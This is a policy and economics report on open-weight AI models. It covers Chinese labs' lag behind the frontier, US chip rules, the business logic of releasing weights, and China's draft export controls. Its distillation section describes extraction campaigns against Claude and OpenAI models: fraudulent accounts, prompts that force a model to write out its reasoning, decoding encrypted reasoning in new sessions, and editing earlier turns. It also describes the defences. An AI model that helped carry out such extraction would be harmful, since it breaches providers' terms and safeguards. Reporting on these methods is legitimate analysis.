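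Three eras are little evidence for that conclusion. The halving also depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the third era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which is about 30 percent faster than in the reasoning era. Open models can also match an era's first model and still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 Pro. In the third era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the second.

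The cycles fit Epoch's argument about compute. Richer companies can run more experiments, so they are more likely to find the method that starts an era. Once the method is known, reproducing a particular model takes steadily less compute, and a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can do it while they work on something else. An importer therefore faces the longest wait just after a breakthrough, when a new capability gives its holders the most advantage.

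Open-model developers may find it harder to catch up in future cycles. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to speed up their own research with their best models, and these companies can run far more copies of those models than a poorer rival can. In April 2026 it judged these gains perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. If the gains grow, the capability gap could widen even while the compute gap stays tenfold.

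### Accusations of distillation

Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude in China and does not allow anyone to train a competing model on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI has similar restrictions on training. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

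Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. The company attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek over two weeks in July, and 3.4 million to Z.ai over 17 days. Alibaba's operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period.

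Much of this effort went into extracting hidden reasoning. Closed developers send customers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, or a coded reference to it, instead of the readable text. The customer's software sends this back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in a new session.

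OpenAI described a similar method on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, most of them in two days in July, and linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for that link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the requests did not necessarily succeed. At 10,000 tokens each, 16,000 successful requests would have produced 160 million tokens, or 4 percent of what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The campaign OpenAI caught therefore probably produced too little data to train a model, though enough to test a method.

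US security agencies issued their own warning about distillation in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Most large developers do distil their own models, but the dispute is over fake accounts and breaches of the terms of service.

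### How well the defences work

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to one organisation, and bans them together. It also uses software to detect requests that seem designed to extract training data. Accounts that show signs of resale or of use from China may have to verify their identity. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training a student model. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has stopped customers from reusing each other's encrypted reasoning and now withholds output that might expose it. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and their attacks stopped working after they told the companies.

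These measures need to block nearly all distillation, because even a small fraction of the data can be enough. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 10,000 tokens, as Epoch assumed for MiniMax, they totalled about 1.5 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 15 billion, almost four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic watched Z.ai's staff give up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and turn to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they ththe safeguards there were weaker. The defences work best on capabilities that only one or two well-guarded models have, which are also the ones that open models lack.

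### How much distillation explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports both views in its summary of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. The review shows that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but it cannot show how much worse the leading models would be without it.

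Whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from American models is disputed. The Trump administration alleged in July that it had, and Moonshot credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). OpenAI's president said at the time that it was too early to tell. All the parties have something to gain from their version. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the chip controls that its account is meant to justify, while Moonshot would be admitting to fraud if it accepted the allegation.

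Anthropic's exchange counts are good evidence that companies tried to distil Claude on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much it helped, because nobody outside the companies knows which exchanges went into which model or what the model could do beforehand. The new defences may eventually provide a better test. If distillation matters as much as the US official believes, Chinese progress should slow noticeably once developers can collect fewer outputs. Moonshot published a model at the level of Fable 5.1 in November, two months after Anthropic had tightened its protections, but Moonshot could have collected the data earlier or from other models.

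### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

American chip restrictions affect both training and distillation, because a developer needs chips to train a model on the outputs it collects. Nvidia has needed a US licence to ship its H100 chips to China since 2022. Most lawyers thought Chinese companies could still legally rent time on such chips in data centres abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes that growth to demand from China. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

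The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

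A cluster of 750 H100s is small for a frontier developer. At 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates were used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that is now almost two years old. Splitting a training run among several sites would not avoid the limit, because data centres that share workloads count as one.

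The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A licence is also required when someone else uses the rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Separately, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

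How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how many licences the bureau grants and whether the rule survives. The bureau had advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and it had asked Congress for the power to regulate such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, which could be grounds for a legal challenge. The government is also divided. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions and spoke of a very good relationship with China.

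### Delays to the next Chinese models

Reuters reported the first signs of an effect in late November. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model by the end of the year, but the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

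Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. If it loses all its overseas compute, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more, and a person with knowledge of its operations estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. The same person said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has also abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, as The Information first reported. Another source said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

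Most of these details each come from a single anonymous source, and the longest delays would occur only under a complete cutoff, which had not happened. Developers also miss deadlines for ordinary technical reasons. Still, the sources describe delays from both inputs that Chinese developers have used to offset their shortage, and the Z.ai delay began before the chip rule existed.

Longer intervals between releases would hurt importers even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose every Kimi flagship came out 64 days behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other open model appeared in between. Just before the next release, the lag would reach about eight months if Moonshot published every six months, and about 14 months if it published once a year. In practice, other developers fill some of the gaps, but an importer that depends on a single model family cannot rely on them to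 do so.

### What could keep the delay short

Chinese developers may find more efficiency gains of their own. In place of GLM-5.5, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that holds up outside Z.ai's own tests, the design reduces the necessary size by a factor of about three or four, comparable to the reduction assumed for distillation above. But American companies could adopt the same idea once they understood it.

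Chinese chips could also replace some of the American ones. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers working in its offices, but never completed a successful run. It trained the model on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for inference, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) quoted a US-based researcher who thought Chinese chips would catch up in time. One failure in 2025 is weak evidence of what Huawei's chips can do at the end of 2026. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has also looked for more capacity to rent in Europe, but the American rule applies there too.

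Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot expand its chip production fast enough. It is much less sure about later years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

This applies to open models only because developers with little compute publish most of the best ones. A company with as much compute as OpenAI or Google could train an open model at the frontier, and the only delay would be however long it chose to keep the weights private.

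## Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Whether and when to publish weights is mostly a business decision. A company that publishes gives up part of what it could charge for the model and hopes to earn more some other way. This trade-off changes as the company grows and its rivals act, so companies change their minds. Baidu, China's largest search company, was committed to closed models until DeepSeek released R1. It then published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model and, according to Epoch AI, cited DeepSeek as a motive. Meta moved from open models to closed ones and partly back in little more than two years.

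### What a company gains

Publishing weights helps newcomers most, because few customers know them and even fewer trust them. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. Webster and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the company opened later versions because the first got so little response. Developers found the later versions cheap and good at coding, and in July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 made the front page of the *New York Times*. Open weights also win customers who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company, since they can run the model themselves or choose a host they trust.

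Publishing weights lets a developer with few chips serve more customers through other companies' machines. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when demand surged after K3's launch. Once it published the weights, hosting companies could serve the customers it lacked the capacity to take on.

Outsiders also improve an open model at their own expense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, where he also cited privacy and the safety benefits of outside scrutiny. When the Chinese company MiniMax opened its M3 model in June 2026, the chipmaker Moore Threads had it running on its own processors the same day. The developer's competitors also get the benefit of such work for free.

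Publishing may help with recruitment too, because researchers like their work to be seen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that openness gives a company cultural appeal. Nobody has measured how much it helps, and closed American companies draw researchers away with higher salaries.

Companies that publish weights gain most dependably by selling something that people need more of when models are free. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers. MiniMax sells custom work. HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic model from MiniMax, which trained its M3 model further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN released the Arabic model in September 2026. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") reports that, by HUMAIN's own figures, the model averages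 89 percent on seven Arabic benchmarks and beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Investors can also pay for a release. In February 2026 Z.ai revealed that it had made a popular anonymous model on OpenRouter, and its shares rose more than 38 percent that day. However, Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* quotes an analyst at Counterpoint Research who called an open model a strong way to distribute a product but "not a complete business model". The analyst added that a stock market listing can fund the next round of training but does not create lasting revenue.

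### What release costs

When a company publishes weights, the money from each request goes to whoever owns the servers. More than ten hosting companies sell access to Kimi K3, and many of them run it on their own chips. A host has not paid for training, so it can make a profit at any price above the cost of chips, electricity and staff. Hosts with the same weights can compete only on price, speed and service, which pushes prices down towards that cost. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens per output token. The median leading open model was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper.

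Competitors can also build on the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help make its agent Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own open model, Inkling.

Meanwhile the developer still has to pay for research and training. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development and took in 954 million yuan (about $140 million) in revenue, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). The API brought in 86.5 percent of the revenue. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts the API's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of serving customers, at 24.6 percent, up from just below zero. The API's gross profit was therefore about 200 million yuan, less than a tenth of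 what Z.ai spent on research and development.

Z.ai's finances are improving quickly. In August it brought in about $130 million in revenue, almost as much as in the first half of the year. A year at that pace and the same margin would leave about $390 million before research spending, enough to cover nearly two thirds of that spending at the first-half rate. J.P. Morgan analysts expect an adjusted profit by 2028. Until then, investors are covering much of the cost of the models Z.ai releases for free.

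### A rule for the decision

A profit-seeking company should publish a model's weights when it would gain more elsewhere than it would lose in model revenue. For example, suppose a hypothetical company earns 100 a year from a closed model. If it publishes the weights, 40 percent of its customers move to other hosts, which reduces its revenue to 60. It then has to cut prices by 30 percent to keep the remaining customers, which leaves 60 × 0.7 = 42. The release therefore has to bring in at least 58 elsewhere.

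The drop in revenue overstates the loss, because a company with fewer customers also needs fewer chips. At Z.ai's margin of 24.6 percent, sales of 100 leave a gross profit of 24.6. After the release, the company would spend about 45 to serve customers who pay only 42, losing about 3. The release would have to add about 28 in profit to make up the difference. At a hypothetical margin of 80 percent, gross profit would fall from 80 to 30, and the release would have to add 50. A company with a highly profitable API therefore has more to lose from publishing than one that barely covers its costs.

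A company's size matters even more. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $1 billion in October 2026. On the invented percentages, Moonshot would have to replace $580 million a year. It could plausibly do so through publicity and investors, since it is considering a share sale of up to $5 billion. Anthropic, with annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, would have to replace almost $38 billion. It is hard to think of a product that Anthropic could sell $38 billion more of by giving Claude away.

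The rule also explains why a company can stop publishing weights as it succeeds. In June, Moonshot's recurring revenue was $300 million, so the same percentages would have cost it $174 million. It expects $2 billion by December, which would raise the cost to more than $1.1 billion. The publicity from a release is unlikely to grow as fast, because most potential customers have already heard of Kimi.

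### Meta's reversals

In 2024 Meta made its money from advertising and had almost no model revenue to lose. Zuckerberg said that releasing its Llama models did not "undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers (Fortune, 2025). Llama became the base for national projects in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile, and gave Meta influence it could not have gained through its API.

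A year later, Meta was spending heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 8 April 2026, the new labs launched their first model, Muse Spark, as a closed product, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Spark was unsuitable for open release "in its current form" for safety reasons.

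Meta moved back towards openness on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to have an argument for government support while Washington was encouraging American open models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points instead to customers, who faced rising bills for running AI and wanted more control over their models.

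These explanations all fit the rule. A company earns little from a closed model that trails its competitors, so it gives up little by publishing the weights. By the same logic, if a future Muse model led the market, Meta should have a strong reason to keep it closed.

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, after additional safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters and a licence with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it free. Meta now also sells access to its models through its own API, which weakens Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta loses nothing when other companies host its models.

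### Smaller models, later weights and stricter licences

Companies have found several options between a fully closed model and a free one that let them keep most of the revenue and some of the goodwill.

Some companies publish only their weaker models. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence in two sizes, the larger with about 117 billion parameters. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was much stronger and closed. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it, so gpt-oss could replace only the cheaper end of OpenAI's sales. Google does much the same with its open Gemma and closed Gemini models. Meta went further with Glimmer, which it made by distilling Spark, a larger model that was still closed at the time.

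Alibaba long offered open Qwen models for most uses and kept its top model, Max, closed. In the spring of 2026 it kept its best model closed, as it had with earlier Max models, although Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* calls this the first time. Observers wondered whether the Chinese government was behind the decision, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their best models, which suggested that Alibaba was following its own strategy. A cloud company can earn more from a model that customers can use only on its cloud.

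Alibaba changed course that summer. On 19 July, three days after Kimi K3's launch, it previewed Qwen 3.8 at a tenth of the standard price and promised to publish the weights. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so anyone who wanted K3 had to use Moonshot's app or API. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests Alibaba partly wanted to disrupt this exclusivity. When Alibaba launched the full 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max in early August, it said the weights would follow the next week. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) describes it as the first Max model Alibaba had decided to open.

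To explain this decision, the rule must also count harm to a competitor as a gain. A free model as good as K3 would lower the price Moonshot could charge. Moonshot gets more than 70 percent of its recurring revenue from its API, while Alibaba can earn money from renting out computers whichever model customers run on them. But Alibaba has this motive only while Moonshot is a threat, and it already plans to charge its heaviest users.

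A second approach is to sell the model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3, from 16 to 27 July. Meta launched Spark 1.2 on 5 August and waited 71 days. If a model sells evenly over six months before a successor replaces it, an 11-day delay protects 6 percent of its sales and a 71-day delay protects 39 percent. For the invented company above, the longer delay would cut the loss from 58 to about 35. Real sales are probably concentrated around the launch, when interest is highest, so even Moonshot's short delay may have protected more than 6 percent of sales.

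A third is to use the licence to charge some commercial users. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3's licence is much stricter. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of K3 if its total revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. The threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud company. Companies can still use K3 internally or build it into a feature of another product for free.

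In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Until then the industry had treated about 20 percent as the ceiling. The talks were stuck on how to measure that revenue. A large customer often signs one yearly contract for many cloud services, so somebody has to decide how much of the payment is for K3. Moonshot also wants to check how many tokens the cloud companies sell, but they have to protect their customers' data.

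Some smaller cloud companies have already agreed to share revenue. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* also reports that the hosts Together and Modal charge about the same for K3 as Moonshot, whose prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It found no evidence that Moonshot sets the hosts' prices. But a royalty alone would keep prices up, because a host that pays 30 percent of its revenue has to charge at least 1.43 times its own costs (1 ÷ 0.7) to break even.

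For the invented company, the royalty and the higher prices together make a large difference:

| Invented case | Own sales | Hosts' sales | Royalty | Total income | Needed from other gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Open, no royalty | 42 | 28 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Open, 30% royalty, prices fall | 42 | 28 | 8.4 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| Open, 30% royalty, prices hold | 60 | 40 | 12 | 72 | 28 |

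In the last case, the hosts could cover the remaining 28 by selling about 93 worth of access to new customers, since 30 percent of 93 is 28. This is realistic for a company as short of chips as Moonshot. Its recurring revenue more than tripled between June and October, a period that includes the release of K3's weights. Nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown with a closed model, but the release did not stop that growth.

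MiniMax's licence for M3 has the same $20 million threshold but counts only the revenue of the product that uses the model. Smaller commercial users have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company.

Z.ai's releases show how unsettled these policies are. In August it published GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, under the MIT licence with no conditions. For the full GLM-5.3, whose weights it had delayed over fears of misuse, it wrote its own licence. TMTPost explains that Z.ai earns most of its money from its own API and treats free weights as advertising for it. Z.ai had first offered the Flash model anonymously and free of charge for six days, at its own expense, to more than 500,000 users. But a developer who likes an open model can buy it from any host, which weakens TMTPost's explanation. Free weights also put more of Z.ai's revenue at risk than they used to. A year earlier,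 it made 85 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, where free copies compete less directly with what it sells.

These licences affect importers unequally. An insurer that uses K3 to draft replies needs no agreement with Moonshot, though it would apparently have to show customers the name "Kimi K3" if the service earned more than $20 million a month. A national cloud company that wants to offer K3 to ministries and local firms does need an agreement, and Moonshot can refuse or raise the price. The company's country then depends on its supplier again, much as it would with a closed model. Webster and Xu add that the US government could forbid a contract with Moonshot more easily than a download.

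### Companies with something else to sell

Nvidia earns money from open models whoever makes them, because most of them run on its chips. It publishes its own Nemotron models and was among the investors who put $2 billion into Reflection AI, the American startup behind the open model Beam, in October 2025. Reflection planned to earn money from large companies and governments that build on its models. The investment can make sense for Nvidia even if Reflection never recovers its training costs, provided that Beam's users buy enough Nvidia chips, but not all of Reflection's shareholders benefit from chip sales.

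Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache licence. The company sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, so a good free model brings in paying customers who want to adapt it. Selling fine-tuning suits an open release better than selling plain access, because any host can run Inkling but few offer the tools and expertise to retrain it. As a newcomer, Thinking Machines also gains attention from the release, as Moonshot did from its first open models.

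Mistral has changed its policy several times. It released its first model in September 2023 under the Apache licence, but kept its flagship Mistral Large closed in February 2024 and sold it through Microsoft's cloud. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but required commercial users to get a separate licence. It returned to the Apache licence for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Mistral has also moved into computing with Mistral Compute, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that the company's work on cloud services for governments is still growing. Morocco has hired it to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. Customers like these pay for control over their AI, and open weights provide much of that control.

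### Who will keep publishing their best model

Nvidia has the most lasting reason to publish weights, since every free model that people run helps sell chips. But a model does not need to be at the frontier to do that. Nvidia's largest customers include the companies that sell closed models, and a free Nemotron as good as theirs would hurt their business. Nvidia is therefore likely to keep publishing useful weights, but much less likely to publish weights that match the best closed models.

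Cloud companies are in a similar position. Customers who run Amazon's open model Ergo may well rent Amazon's machines, but any other cloud can offer Ergo too. If Amazon or Alibaba had a model clearly better than everyone else's, it could attract more customers by keeping that model exclusive. Alibaba kept its Max models exclusive until the summer of 2026.

Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines have built their businesses around customers who want their own copy of a model that they can adapt, so they would lose part of what they sell if they stopped publishing weights. All three have much less money than the leading AI companies. Unless backers such as Nvidia keep funding them, they may lose the ability to train models worth importing while they still have a reason to publish.

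Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax supply many of the strongest open weights today, but their reasons for publishing are the most likely to change. They publish because they are still fairly small, short of chips and in need of attention. If they succeed, their API revenue will grow and each release will cost them more. Z.ai and MiniMax already answer to public shareholders, and Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. All three will probably delay releases longer and tighten their licences before they stop publishing altogether. DeepSeek is harder to classify. It grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early models, and it has charged only $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, compared with $15 for K3. A company that cares less about sales gives up less by publishing, but its policy depends heavily on what its founder wants.

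Meta can afford to publish whatever models it likes, but its preference can change quickly, as it has since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no commercial reason to publish their best models while customers pay so much for access. OpenAI and Google will probably continue to release smaller models, since doing so costs them little and keeps developers familiar with their technology.

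## China's controls on exporting model weights

Chinese companies can keep supplying the strongest open weights only as long as their government lets them. Leicht worries that Beijing could stop the releases once other countries depend on them. China controls technology exports through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which until recently left out large AI models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to add them. Since that day, developers have had to register exports of the technologies in the proposed catalogue.

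### Why Beijing allows open releases

Open models give China influence abroad. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years. China had just launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries. World Journal's *中國AI戰略 3關鍵字布局全球* describes these steps, along with work on several new technical standards, as a bid for early influence over how the world governs AI. Free models probably help that bid, since a country whose engineers already build on Qwen has less reason to resist Chinese standards.

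Market share is another reason. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen on Hugging Face. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that people who use Qwen may also buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' expensive products, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

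### Why Beijing might limit them

The first of the four points in Xi's speech at the conference called for openness and innovation, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." Xi also said, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

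Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because China already monitors its internet closely and the most capable models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible trigger. Officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish, but they could judge a stronger model differently.

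Officials also want to keep know-how and companies in China. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, an article in the state-run Global Times, blames American investment rules for such relocations. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and took its whole team and technology to the United States.

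By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to Chinese AI models, according to three anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of them said the talks covered the most advanced models, both open and closed, and that the limits might apply only to future models. Officials were worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese software. They also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI startups.

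Chinese legal experts had already suggested a three-tier system at a roundtable in May. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and pass a security review for more advanced ones. They could not release the most sensitive frontier models, or could release them only inside China. A Supreme People's Court journal published a summary, which shows that the idea had reached official circles but not that the government had adopted it.

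### Announcement 48

The ministries' Announcement 48 contains a draft revision of the catalogue and a duty already in force. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and cannot export a prohibited one, as China Daily explained when the ministries last revised the catalogue in 2025. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

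The registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue does. A company has to register before it does any of the following with a technology on the draft list:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad
- licenses the technology for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control, as Manus did
- does anything else that the ministry later specifies

Companies must also register exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. They tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) gives licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register. The firm stresses that registration is separate from an export licence, which companies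 would need only once the draft becomes final.

An open release is hard to fit into this system because it has no named recipient, contract or price. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and interprets this one as a way for Beijing to gather information before deciding what to license.

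### Which models the draft covers

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model is among the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the finished weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

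No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that training the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, as did a later California law.

Chinese developers reach the parameter threshold much sooner than the computing threshold because of how they design their models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Moonshot would have to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, 6 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit on training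 operations alone would therefore miss many large Chinese models.

By ChinaTalk's count, the only Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in October were Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. But the 2-trillion threshold could soon cover most Chinese flagships. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. Developers could also stay below the threshold by building smaller models that match the larger ones, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.4.

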